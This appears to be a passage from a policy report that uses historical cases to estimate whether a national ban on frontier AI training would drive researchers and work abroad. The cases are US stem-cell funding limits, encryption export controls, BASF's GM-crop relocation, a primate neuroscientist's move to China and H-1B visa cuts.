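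Levine's respondents gave similar reasons. When asked for the most important factor in a decision to move, 37 per cent of group leaders chose the strength of the network of collaborators at the new institution, and 15 per cent chose state funding for stem-cell research. Among postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, 35 per cent chose the availability of tenure. In his statistical model, tenured group leaders and those over 55 were less likely to leave.

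Some 34 per cent of stem-cell group leaders in the survey thought they would probably leave their institution within three to four years to study stem cells elsewhere, which could mean another American university. The figure for group leaders in other fields was 21 per cent. Levine found that working in a state with restrictive stem-cell laws raised a stem-cell scientist's stated likelihood of leaving by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Once his model accounted for this, working on stem cells made no significant difference to that likelihood. Scientists could escape a state law without emigrating, and California accounted for nearly 34 per cent of the offers to stem-cell scientists but 11 per cent of those to the control group.

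*Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010) found that permissive laws were a significant predictor of which foreign countries stem-cell scientists preferred. Singapore appealed to them in particular. China appealed to American scientists in every biomedical field, but almost only to members of the Chinese diaspora. Similarly, few AI researchers without a Chinese first degree have settled in China.

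### Where hESC researchers moved

Scientists print their affiliations on their papers, so a change of address in MEDLINE, a public index of biomedical articles, usually reveals a move. Records for 1998 to 2008 separate American life scientists into four groups according to the words in their titles and abstracts:

- hESC researchers, whose papers mention both stem cells and human embryos;
- embryonic stem-cell researchers who do not mention human embryos, and who may work with mice, for example;
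- other stem-cell researchers;
- life scientists who have never published on stem cells or with anyone who has.

A scientist with papers in several categories belongs to the one closest to hESC work. Scientists count as hESC researchers from three years before their hESC paper came out, because research takes time to appear in print.

If the policy drove people out, hESC researchers should have gone abroad more often after 2001, while the other groups moved as before. Among researchers who changed city in a given year, those working on hESCs were about as likely to go abroad as other life scientists from 1998 to 2002. The share of hESC movers going abroad rose suddenly in 2003, fell back quickly, and after 2005 tended to be lower than the others'. Movers who worked on animal embryonic cells were more likely to go abroad than other life scientists for most of the period, and neither Bush's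 policy nor Proposition 71 changed this.

The 2003 rise in emigration stands out when hESC researchers are compared only with other stem-cell researchers, who have similar careers and employers. It falls short of the usual 95 per cent threshold for statistical significance when the comparison group is life scientists with no connection to stem cells. Few hESC researchers moved in any one year, so a handful of decisions could create or hide a spike. The evidence is too weak to establish that the policy increased emigration, but it does not rule out a small, brief increase.

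Like Interface's figures on job changers, these shares cover only people who moved, so even a large rise would mean few extra emigrants.

The classification probably also exaggerates emigration. The hESC group includes scientists who went abroad and published on hESCs there, but not those who gave up plans for hESC research because of the policy and so never published on it. Even with this bias, the records show only one unusual year.

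Moves within the United States changed more clearly. Among hESC researchers outside California who changed city, 5 per cent chose California in 2003 and 12 per cent in 2006, after voters had approved Proposition 71. The share then returned to about 7 per cent, the normal level for life scientists. The increase between 2002 and 2006 is statistically significant. Scientists already in California also became less likely to leave. In years when more hESC researchers went abroad, fewer went to California. After 2004, more went to California and fewer went abroad, which suggests that some chose California instead of emigrating.

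Many of these researchers moved before the money arrived. Lawsuits delayed the bonds that were to finance Proposition 71, and the state institute it created did not make its first grants, totaling $12.1 million, until April 2006. Levine had expected a surge once the courts resolved the lawsuits, according to Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem cell gold rush*. Instead, the small flow of researchers increased temporarily.

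### How much research the United States lost

Scientists who stay may still do less of the restricted work. Furman and colleagues measured this through citations, reasoning that new papers in a field cite the discoveries they build on. They took 16 hESC papers that a June 2001 NIH report had treated as fundamental and counted citations to them in each year from 1996 to 2007. They assigned each citing paper to the United States or the rest of the world by the address of its reprint author, the person readers write to for copies.

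For a control group they used 51 founding papers on RNA interference (RNAi), a method of silencing genes. American scientists had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, and both spread abroad at similar rates before 2001, but no government restricted RNAi. In simplified form, the comparison for any period is:

R = (US citations to hESC papers ÷ foreign citations to hESC papers) ÷ (US citations to RNAi papers ÷ foreign citations to RNAi papers)

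The estimated effect of the policy is *R* afterwards divided by *R* before 2001. A result of 1 means American hESC research kept pace, and 0.6 means it fell 40 per cent below the expected level. The full model also adjusts for the year, the age of each paper and how often each paper attracts citations.

With RNAi as the control, American hESC research was 35 to 40 per cent below expectation over the whole period, with most of the loss between 2001 and 2003. By 2007 the American figure was no longer statistically distinguishable from the foreign one. Furman and colleagues then repeated the calculation with two other control groups.

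| Control group | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNAi papers | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Papers next to the hESC papers in the same journals | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Other stem-cell papers | 0.72 (not significant) | 0.64 | 1.05 (not significant) |

The drop in 2002 and 2003 appears with every control group, but it is smaller, and the recovery is complete, when the control group is other stem-cell research. Furman and colleagues prefer RNAi research as the control because a laboratory that could not get money for human embryonic cells might switch to mouse or adult cells, so the policy would also affect the other stem-cell papers.

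But switching of this kind would have raised American output on mouse and adult cells, making the hESC shortfall look larger against that control, and it looks smaller. Either the policy also hurt related research, perhaps because the same laboratories did both, or the United States was losing ground in stem-cell science for other reasons. In the second case, the policy caused only part of the 35 to 40 per cent shortfall.

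The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to the policy. American output in 2001 was already about half the expected level, although Bush announced the policy only in August and a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, and they accept that this uncertainty may have discouraged research more than the policy itself did. Pedersen's departure fits this interpretation. A ban on AI training that a legislature debated for two years might likewise begin to reduce research well before it became law.

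Private money explains much of the recovery. Stem-cell research output at the 25 leading American universities fell in 2002 and 2003 but then returned almost to the expected level, while other institutions recovered only partly. Leading universities could raise private funds; Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Little state money had reached laboratories when the rebound began.

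American scientists also kept entering the field while American output lagged. *An international gap in human ES cell research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) found only 132 papers up to the end of 2004 that had used or derived hESCs, and a widening gap between American and foreign publication rates after 2002. But 32 of the 74 institutions that published their first such paper in 2003 or 2004 were American.

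However, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) later concluded in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that, after a brief lag, the policy had no significant effect on the total volume of American human embryonic stem cell (hESC) research. They searched titles and abstracts for all hESC papers up to 2010 and found 1,847. American authors accounted for 34 per cent of these, compared with 31 per cent of papers on other stem cells since 1980 and 34 per cent of papers on RNAi.

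The two studies disagree less than their headline results imply. Both find an early drop followed by a recovery, but they weight the years differently. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 hESC papers in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2 per cent of their total, so even a severe American shortfall in those years would hardly change a share calculated over the whole period. Furman and colleagues estimated the effect for each group of years and stopped in 2007, so the early losses count for more in their average.

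They also measured different things. The 16 founding papers attracted roughly 5,000 citations, far more than the number of hESC papers, so many of the citing authors did not work with the cells. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a line of research that broke away from the founding papers, whereas a keyword search catches such work.

How the two studies count joint papers, by contrast, explains little of the difference between their results. Vakili and colleagues credit a paper to every country on its author list, which could overstate US output if more American scientists worked with foreigners. But when Furman and colleagues counted every paper with any American author as American, their estimates were still 0.48 for 2002 to 2003 and 0.73 for 2004 to 2007.

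Vakili and colleagues benchmarked the US against other countries, which they divided into 34 with flexible policies on human embryonic stem cell (hESC) research and 10 with constrained ones, where law or prevailing norms limited the research.

| Share of papers | hESC, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNAi, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
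| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share held up partly because ten other countries published so little. The United States looks weaker when compared only with the flexible countries. For every 100 papers credited to them, it published 63 on hESCs, 67 on other stem cells and 92 on RNAi. Its lag in hESC research was therefore about a third when measured against RNAi, but only about 6 per cent when measured against other stem-cell research. Furman and colleagues' results vary with the control group in the same direction.

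RNAi may be too high a standard for hESC research, because Israel, Britain and Australia already had strong hESC groups before 2001. Scientists in Israel were reprint authors on four of the 16 founding papers, compared with five for scientists in the United States. Some of the foreign lead in hESC research would probably have developed even without Bush's policy.

### What shifted to other countries

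The most visible change was the growth of collaboration across borders. Vakili and colleagues found that almost 30 per cent of American hESC papers had a foreign co-author. Between 2002 and 2010, American hESC scientists worked with partners in countries with flexible policies 3.9 times as often as with partners in countries with restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times as often in other stem-cell research and RNAi. Furman and colleagues found that joint papers fared better than purely American ones, and that the policy had no detectable effect on joint papers after 2001.

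A collaborator abroad could work on cell lines that an American laboratory could not use federal money to study, while the Americans did a permitted part of the same project. Although nobody had to emigrate, this collaboration still counts as talent export if the foreign partner learned techniques it would otherwise have lacked. The Americans also learned from the partner.

The policy most directly targeted the derivation of new cell lines. Moon and Cho (2014), as summarised by Vakili and colleagues, separated derivation studies from those that used existing lines. American output on derivation fell by 6.12 per cent relative to American hESC research overall. Countries with flexible policies had a 5.2 per cent greater share of derivation research than of other hESC work, and the difference was 17.8 per cent between 2002 and 2005. American scientists collaborated with scientists abroad more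 on derivation than on other topics.

Derivation made up less than a tenth of hESC papers, so this shift barely affected the national totals. It could still have mattered more than its size suggests, because other research uses new lines. But the early field depended heavily on American lines. Two-thirds of the 132 papers that Owen-Smith and McCormick examined used lines from Wisconsin, which laboratories around the world could obtain under a transfer agreement. Only 19 used or described lines that the NIH had not approved, and much of that work took place abroad or in international teams.

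Some foreign governments and scientists saw the US limits as an opportunity. In interviews quoted by Vakili and colleagues, Dominique McMahon found people in China, India and Brazil who considered regenerative medicine a strategic field because countries such as the United States were reluctant to pursue hESC research. The new centre in Cambridge was likewise set up in the hope of benefiting from Britain's liberal laws.

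Furman and colleagues note that Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their commitment to human embryonic stem-cell (hESC) research, but that their funding remained small compared with the limited sums available in the US. They also found that few countries radically changed their hESC policies when Bush did or because of him. Foreign investment therefore probably owed much to the promise of the field, which would have attracted money even without the US limits.

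### Countries with legal bans

Several countries restricted this research much more than the United States did. Austria and Italy did not let scientists derive hESC lines or work on existing ones. Germany allowed research on existing lines but prohibited deriving new ones, and its stem-cell law could also apply to scientists who joined hESC work abroad. The ten constrained countries, including these three, together produced 11 per cent of hESC papers but 28 per cent of papers on other stem cells. Germany and Japan each had 4 per cent of hESC papers, about half their usual share, and Italy had 1 per cent instead of its usual 4.

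The contrast with the American figures suggests that legal prohibitions reduce research far more than limits on public money. The comparison is less precise than it looks, because Vakili and colleagues gave each country one label for the whole period, although some relaxed their rules. The restrictive category also includes countries where social attitudes, rather than bans, discouraged the work, such as Japan, which Furman and colleagues list among the countries with more permissive policies.

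The rise in the flexible countries' share from 43 to 54 per cent does not by itself show that the missing research moved there. Shares must add up to about 100 per cent, so a country's share rises when others publish less, even if its own output stays the same. Suppose that the world would have published 100 hESC papers, divided as in other stem-cell research, with 28 from constrained countries, 43 from flexible ones and 29 from the United States. If the constrained countries published only nine and nobody else changed anything, the flexible countries would have 53 per cent of the remaining 81 papers, the United States 36 per cent and the constrained countries 11 per cent.

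The actual figures were 11, 54 and 34 per cent. These are almost the figures expected if most of the forbidden work in the constrained countries was never done and no scientist or project moved to another country. The match does not prove this, since some scientists may have left while others abroad lost interest, and the result depends on using other stem-cell research as the benchmark. But a loss of research in a country with a ban is not by itself evidence that a rival country gained it.

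### How far the case applies to AI

An AI ban would resemble the stem-cell case in several ways. Like AI, human embryonic stem-cell research was a new, exciting and international field. Many of its scientists rejected the reasons for the restriction, and those with money and contacts found legal ways to continue. Leading AI researchers would have at least as many foreign contacts and offers, and governments abroad would watch for an opportunity, as some did in 2001.

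The 2001 policy banned no research, which is its biggest difference from a national ban on frontier AI training. American scientists could still seek money from donors, companies or, later, the state of California to derive new hESC lines. Louisiana and a few other states did restrict the research, but scientists there could move to Boston without a visa. In the model of departures, these options lowered *w*, the share of researchers who want to continue work that they cannot do at home. A national ban on frontier training would apply in every state and to privately funded work, so its *w* would be higher, perhaps many times higher. The small number of departures after 2001 therefore does not show that few researchers would leave after a ban.

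At most 2.7 per cent of the stem-cell researchers in the mobility records worked for companies, compared with 3.8 per cent of life scientists generally. Most of the others worked at universities and public institutes, where tenure, students and grants make it harder to leave. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, are mostly companies. Their engineers rarely have tenure, and a foreign competitor can hire a whole team at once. These differences suggest that frontier researchers would move more readily than stem-cell professors did.

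Equipment, however, would limit the choice of country more for AI researchers who want to train the largest models than it did for stem-cell scientists. Britain could open a serious hESC centre for £16.5 million, and a laboratory in almost any country could obtain the Wisconsin cell lines and begin work. A stem-cell scientist who left the US in 2001 could choose among Britain, Israel, Sweden, Singapore and other permissive countries, whereas most countries are short of the compute needed to train the largest AI models.

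## Encryption, genetically modified crops and primate research: three restrictions that moved work abroad

American stem-cell scientists mostly stayed home after 2001, but in three other fields legal limits or public hostility sent work abroad. In the 1990s American software companies had strong encryption written overseas to get around export rules. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant-science business to North Carolina. In 2020 the neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis announced that he would leave Tübingen, in Germany, for Shanghai. These cases were chosen because work moved, so they show how such moves happen but can't show how common they are.

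### Encryption written abroad

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the US State Department licensed exports of strong encryption under the same list as weapons. The Commerce Department then took over most of the licensing. The government feared that criminals would use encryption it could not break, according to CNNfn's *Sun may evade U.S. ban* (1997). American companies could write and sell encryption of any strength at home. The restrictions on foreign sales applied to keys longer than 40 bits, according to the trade publisher UBM Channel. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

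The rules also barred Americans from helping foreigners build encryption software that the Americans could not export themselves. Without that provision, a company could have sent an engineer abroad to write the same program again. In a message to a cryptography mailing list, Greg Broiles (1999) wrote that developing software overseas remained lawful as long as US persons neither took part nor supplied technical help or data. Companies could therefore pay foreign programmers to write strong encryption on those terms, and at least three did so or tried to.

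C2Net, a small Californian company, sold a secure web server called Stronghold. Its founder, Sameer Parekh, wrote the first version in the United States. The company then bought a consultancy in Leeds, England, whose staff re-engineered the product for foreign customers. In a mailing-list exchange, Parekh (1997) wrote that all development now took place outside the United States, as did sales to foreign customers. When his correspondent doubted that he could lawfully run the business from Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean, Parekh agreed that he would have to renounce his US citizenship to do so. Emigrating alone would not have freed him from the US rules, but buying a British company gave him a product he could sell anywhere.

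In May 1997 Sun Microsystems, a much larger computer maker, announced that it would sell foreign customers software from Elvis+, a company near Moscow founded by scientists from the Soviet space programme. Sun owned 10 per cent of the company, according to *Sun's Selling Of Encryption To Skirt Policy* (Bank, 1997) in the Wall Street Journal. Elvis+ had built its product around a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging keys and data, that Sun had published two years earlier. Sun maintained that it had given Elvis+ no technical assistance. The plan depended on that claim, because the export controls covered any product that a foreign company developed with American help.

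The government looked into Sun's account. By early July the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had asked Sun and Elvis+ for the program's source code (Gage, 1997, *NSA Requests Source Code From Elvis+*). *Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed*, by the law firm Steptoe, warned that the project might be in serious trouble. In March 1998 Sun was still waiting for the result of a nine-month inquiry (Clark, 1998, *Sun Holding Off On Plans to Market Encryption System*). Officials had delayed the product without forbidding it.

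RSA Data Security, a leading American supplier of encryption software, worked with the Commerce Department while setting up an Australian subsidiary, as its lawyers recount in WilmerHale's *RSA Data Security Adopts New Encryption Export Strategy*. Officials approved the arrangement because the product would use neither American technology nor American personnel, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *RSA's Australian deal* (Bellovin, 1999). Lawyers had not always read the rules this way. A member of the mailing list to which Bellovin posted his summary recalled that, two years earlier, lawyers at Hale and Dorr, the firm that also advised RSA, had told his organisation that US rules applied to a wholly owned foreign subsidiary.

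RSA opened the Brisbane office on 6 January 1999 to bypass the export restrictions and to hire two software engineers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, according to Wired (1999). In 1995 the two Australians had released SSLeay, a free program that implemented the standard method of protecting web connections. RSA made Young chief technical officer of the subsidiary and Hudson its technical director of development, and based the new product on SSLeay, according to American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley*. The product supported keys of any length. Tech Monitor reported that RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, argued that the company could compete abroad with rivals such as Baltimore only by producing offshore.

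This work did not require American experts to move abroad. Young and Hudson had acquired their skills in Australia before RSA hired them, and C2Net was in dispute with RSA over the rights to their work, according to *RSA v. C2* (John Young, 1999). The United States lost some development work to a new American-owned laboratory in Australia, but it kept its expertise because American programmers could still write strong encryption for the domestic market. Foreign competitors probably gained more from the rules than the offshore laboratories did. By the late 1990s, companies from Germany, Switzerland, Finland, Russia and many other countries were selling strong encryption and faced fewer American rivals.

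Little is known about whether American programmers emigrated to do this work. Reports from the time covered companies and products, and programmers gained little by emigrating unless they also gave up their citizenship. In the model of departures, a rule that still applies to citizens abroad lowers *f*, the share of people free to go.

An offshore laboratory is also subject to the host government's restrictions. In December 1998 the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and related technology, agreed to work towards common encryption rules. Bellovin noted that Australia might tighten its controls as a result, and RSA already needed Australian approval to export.

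The United States relaxed its encryption export rules on 14 January 2000, after a long struggle with the computer industry. The industry regarded the change as a victory, according to Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. Both worked for Sun, a computer company, so they were close to the industry's side. Some companies still found the approval process burdensome a year later, eWeek's *Crypto Headache* (2001) reported, but the main legal reason for RSA's Brisbane office had gone after about twelve months.

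A national ban on frontier training would be stricter than these rules, which did not restrict domestic work, but RSA's experience shows how the ban's rule about companies could fail. If legislators did not specify whether a foreign subsidiary counted as a domestic company, an American laboratory could fund a team of foreigners abroad without involving its own engineers. Sun's plan suggests a second gap, since a foreign team can build on an American company's published methods without speaking to its staff.

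### BASF's plant-science headquarters

Genetically modified crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, for example to make them resist a disease. On 16 January 2012 BASF announced that it would concentrate its work on these crops in North and South America and move the headquarters of its subsidiary BASF Plant Science from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. It also stopped developing products meant only for European farmers, according to PotatoPro's *BASF stops development of GM Potatoes* (2012), which reproduced the company's release.

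BASF complained that it could not expect to sell the results of its research in Europe, although the research itself was still legal there. Stefan Marcinowski, a member of its board, blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians, and concluded that investing in crops solely for Europe made no business sense (Grainews, *BASF to focus plant biotech work on Americas*). Peter Eckes, president of BASF Plant Science, named both the political climate and "the regulatory conditions" (ISAAA, *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S*, 2012). Companies have good reason to give public explanations that put pressure on regulators, but BASF also acted on its words by abandoning projects on which it had already spent money.

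BASF expected to cut 140 jobs in Europe, according to Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe*. This figure does not show how many people moved to the United States, because someone whose job was cut could have taken a job in Raleigh, transferred to another BASF site in Europe or joined a different employer.

Chemistry World's report that BASF was moving its biotechnology research to the United States overstates the change. Two of the three main research centres named in the company's release were in Europe, in Ghent, Belgium, and Berlin. BASF planned to close its sites at Gatersleben in Germany and Svalöv in Sweden and to keep a few functions in Limburgerhof. Eckes insisted that the company was not leaving Europe completely.

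BASF moved quickly because it already had plant scientists in North Carolina, where they had worked since 1998 on a site the company opened in 1986. In February 2012, a month after the announcement, it committed $33 million to new facilities there. The site employed about 780 people, including some who worked on insecticides and other crop protection (BASF, 2012). A company without a foreign laboratory would have had to build one and hire staff before it could transfer any work.

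Some of the European work stopped instead of moving abroad, as some embryonic stem-cell research did in the countries that prohibited it. The halted projects included three potatoes modified for their starch, another that resisted late blight, and a wheat that resisted fungal disease, according to a copy of the release published by GMWatch (2012), a campaign group opposed to such crops. BASF had designed these crops for European fields, so it had little reason to continue developing them in Raleigh. It at first kept its pending European applications for the potatoes, but BASF (2013) announced a year later that it was dropping those too.

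The American site also faced cuts. In February 2016 BASF (2016) announced that it would streamline its plant-biotechnology research in North America as well as Europe and concentrate on the projects most likely to succeed. The 2012 headquarters move is therefore weak evidence of how much research North Carolina gained in the long run.

Europe lost a headquarters, several sites and a line of products, but it kept two of the company's main laboratories and their staff. The count of 140 jobs also excludes public research. Plant scientists at European universities worked in the same political climate, but their employers could not transfer them to Raleigh, so the company's reorganisation is not evidence that they left.

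BASF followed its customers, so its case is a poor match for a ban on AI training. A country that banned training might still let its citizens buy access to foreign frontier models. Companies could then train abroad and still sell to the home market, which would give them a stronger reason to move than BASF had. If the country also banned the use of such models, companies would lose those sales wherever they trained, and only sales to foreign customers could justify moving.

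### Nikos Logothetis and the Shanghai primate centre

Logothetis directed a department at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, where he studied perception partly by recording brain activity in macaque monkeys. In 2014 the German animal-rights group SOKO Tierschutz placed a caretaker in his laboratory who secretly filmed about 100 hours of work over six months. Television stations broadcast some of the footage, around 800 people demonstrated outside the laboratory, and Logothetis and his family received death threats, according to The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging*.

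Nikos Logothetis gave up research on monkeys long before he left Germany. In January 2015 prosecutors opened an investigation under the country's Animal Protection Act, and on 30 April the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics announced that he would work only on rodents. Its press release, *Forschungsausrichtung von Nikos Logothetis am Max-Planck-Institut für biologische Kybernetik*, cited personal reasons and added that experiments on rats could not replace research on primates. The broadcaster DW attributed the decision to the stress of the scandal. More than 2,000 scientists signed a motion of solidarity within 48 hours, according to the University of Tübingen's *Solidarity with Neuroscientist Professor Nikos* (2015).

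The legal pressure lasted until the end of 2018. That year prosecutors sought a penalty order, which lets a German court punish a minor offence without a trial unless the accused objects. Logothetis objected, and in December a Tübingen court dismissed the case shortly before the hearing. This chronology comes from Speaking of Research's *World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China* (2020). The group campaigns for animal research and had defended him throughout, but The Economist also reports that the charges failed.

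His supporters directed much of their anger at his employer, the Max Planck Society. An earlier Speaking of Research open letter (2018) criticised it for taking no legal action against the infiltrator and for being slow to back its director. That summer, the leading neuroscience societies of Europe and the United States also criticised the Max Planck Society's treatment of him. The immediate cause of his departure may well have been the years of hostility and his quarrel with his employer. It was not fear of conviction, because the case against him had ended a year before he announced his departure in January 2020.

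Logothetis's research was still legal in Germany when he left, but it had become very hard for him to do. DW pointed to a similar dispute in Bremen, where a final judgment in 2014 favoured the experiments. Scientists at the German Primate Center in Göttingen continued invasive work on macaques under government permits, as the methods described in *Histological assessment of optogenetic tools to study fronto-visual and fronto-parietal cortical networks* (2020) show.

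In Shanghai he became co-director, with the Chinese neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo, of the International Center for Primate Brain Research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the city government had founded the centre in February 2018, according to a job notice on the website X-MOL. It was to house around 6,000 primates, including genetically modified monkeys, according to *Invasive Research on Non-Human Primates* (2021), a paper critical of such experiments. A recruitment notice from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, *国际灵长类脑研究中心Dr. Henry Evrard组招聘副研究员* (2023), advertised internationally competitive pay.

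Logothetis gave a scientific reason for the choice when he accepted an award from the academy in January 2026, saying that a multidisciplinary team was easier to assemble in China than in the West (Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Prof. Nikos Logothetis from Center for Excellence in Brain Science* (2026)). A speech thanking one's hosts is weak evidence of motive, but Goran Angelovski, a chemist who led a group in Tübingen and went with him, also mentioned a scientific attraction. Angelovski develops chemical probes that make brain activity visible in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and Chinese laboratories had made progress on materials that could carry them, according to Zhao (2022), in *Five stories*.

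It is unclear how many people followed Logothetis. Speaking of Research expected "several of his colleagues" to go with their families, and the academy credits him with bringing his entire research team in 2021, but neither gives a number. Both accounts could be true, because the team may have shrunk in the six years after he stopped working with monkeys. At least two group leaders with Tübingen ties run laboratories at the centre: Angelovski and Henry Evrard, who studies how the brain represents the state of the body.

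The transfer took years, and the scientists arrived well before they could work at full strength. In January 2021, a year after the announcement, the centre was still advertising for engineers and technicians to build up its infrastructure. According to The Economist, Logothetis was packing up the Tübingen laboratory that July. In November 2022 Angelovski's laboratory in Shanghai was still unfinished, and he was spending his time on recruitment, planning and papers about results from Germany. He blamed the pandemic for many of the delays, so a move in ordinary years would probably have been faster.

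This is the only one of the three cases that clearly moved expertise from one country to another. Germany lost a well-known director and the group that had built what Zhao describes as the largest in-house collection of calcium-sensitive MRI probes in the scientific literature. The academy says that Logothetis gave crucial support to China's first vertical MRI system, but the claim comes from an award citation, and these tend to present the recipient's work favourably. Germany did not lose the whole field, since the Göttingen centre stayed open.

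His move was also a small part of a larger shift that had already begun. Zimmer's *As Primate Research Drops in Europe, Overseas Options Appeal* reports that European laboratories used nearly 10,000 monkeys in 2008 and about 6,000 in 2011, three years before the secret filming. She names public opposition, regulation and rising costs as the likely causes. *Invasive Research on Non-Human Primates* reports that some Western researchers have outsourced experiments to China, and others have moved there or threatened to. But The Economist attributes most of the growth in East Asian primate research to domestic programmes, so China would probably have become a centre for this work even if Logothetis had stayed in Tübingen.

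China also controlled the supply of monkeys that the research depended on. Its farms supplied most of the monkeys used in American laboratories until February 2020, when Beijing banned exports of wild animals, with exceptions for research subject to government approval. Shortages followed in the United States. Moving to Shanghai therefore gave primate researchers access to animals that were becoming scarce in the West, but the same move would make it harder for AI researchers to get chips.

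## US visa limits, and the work that moved abroad

RSA opened its Brisbane laboratory because American law barred it from exporting a product. Other American companies have expanded abroad because the United States would not admit the people they wanted to hire. Unlike a national research ban, a visa limit restricts who can enter the country and leaves the research legal, but both prevent companies from doing some work at home as planned. An economist has estimated how many jobs moved abroad because of visa limits.

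Visa rules would also affect what happened after a ban, because many frontier researchers in America are foreign. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. All 11 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025).

### Routes into the United States

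Many foreign researchers arrive as students. An F-1 visa lets students stay for as long as their course lasts, and graduates can then work for a year under Optional Practical Training. Those with degrees in science or engineering can extend this by 24 months, as Business Standard's *US student visa rule struck down* (2026) explains.

To stay longer, graduates usually need an H-1B, a temporary work visa that the employer applies for. The government issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Universities are exempt from the limit, so it mainly affects companies. Financial Express' *Huge relief for Indian H-1B workers* reports that the Trump administration has replaced the lottery used when there were too many applications with a process that favours better-paid workers. That should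 help AI laboratories, which pay far more than most employers.

The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no annual limit. A researcher with prizes and heavily cited papers can use it to avoid the competition for H-1Bs, but a talented engineer two years out of university may not have enough achievements to qualify.

A green card gives permanent residence and the freedom to change jobs. For most applicants, the employer must first show the Labor Department that no suitable American worker is available, a stage known as PERM, according to Masuda Funai's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). Country quotas cause the longest waits. American law allows people born in any one country about 7 per cent of each year's green cards, whatever the country's size, and far more Indians and Chinese apply than the limit allows. They can wait many years, Indians often more than a decade, and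 most live on temporary visas meanwhile.

These waits would matter after a ban, because an H-1B worker who loses a job has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change to a different visa or leave the country. If a ban closed a frontier team, its American members could take a year to look for new work, while an Indian colleague on an H-1B might have to leave within two months. The simple model of departures counts only people who want to continue the banned work, so it misses those forced out by their visas, some of whom would have been happy to switch to permitted research.

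Layoffs could also delay green cards for researchers who kept their jobs. An employer that has recently laid people off in the same occupation cannot file a PERM application until it has considered them for the post. According to Masuda Funai, a rule proposed in November 2026 would bar such employers from filing at all for a period. A government that wanted to keep its researchers could exempt layoffs caused by the ban from these rules and give foreign staff longer to find work, without weakening the ban.

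### Hiring abroad after the 2004 cut in visas

In 2004 the annual limit on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, used the cut to study how companies respond when they can't bring in the people they want. She linked visa records to data on US multinationals and their foreign affiliates. The cut affected multinationals that relied heavily on skilled foreign workers much more than those that did not, so the less dependent companies served as the control group.

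After the visa cut, companies that depended on skilled foreigners increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27 per cent more than other companies did, according to Glennon's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (NBER, 2020). She estimates that multinationals hired 0.4 employees abroad for every visa rejection, and the most globalised companies 0.9. Canada, India and China gained the most, so only part of the work went to a US rival.

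The comparison assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate abroad. If the dependent companies were already expanding faster there, for example because lower pay drew software firms to India, the 27 per cent would overstate the effect of the cut. The estimates also count jobs, not people. A company that lost an applicant from Bangalore may have hired the same person there, or someone else in Toronto, and either hire would count as a job abroad.

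For AI companies, the gap between 0.4 and 0.9 may matter more than either number, because it suggests that how much work a company offshores depends largely on its existing presence abroad. BASF's quick move to a site it already had in North Carolina fits this pattern. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Google could expand a frontier team abroad much faster than a start-up with one office in San Francisco. Glennon told the Senate Budget Committee that start-ups are particularly likely to fail when they cannot hire immigrants.

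If 200 researchers were barred, Glennon's ratios would imply between 80 and 180 jobs abroad. The number could be higher, because a ban would end all of a company's lawful frontier work at home, whereas a company that loses one visa applicant keeps the rest of the team there. It could also be lower, because the ban's rule about companies could forbid the foreign affiliate from doing the work, which visa limits don't do. The affiliate would also need compute, and Glennon's companies were filling vacancies, which is easier than persuading established staff to move their families.

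### Where researchers thought they might move

Companies can offshore work only to places where people are willing to do it. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey, conducted in September and October 2019, of machine-learning researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17 per cent) completed it. The survey asked which countries they had "a greater than 25% likelihood" of moving to within three years, for work or study, and respondents could choose several.

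The table combines these answers with responses to a separate question about whether visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to good AI research in the respondent's own country. The number of respondents in each country comes from *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), a conference paper on the same survey.

| Country | Respondents living there | Non-residents who might move there | Residents who call visas a serious problem |
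|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 209 | 58% | 69% |
| Britain | 54 | 35% | 44% |
| Canada | 22 | 28% | 29% |
| Switzerland | 22 | 25% | under 20% |
| France | 25 | 16% | under 20% |
| China | 21 | 10% | 16% |

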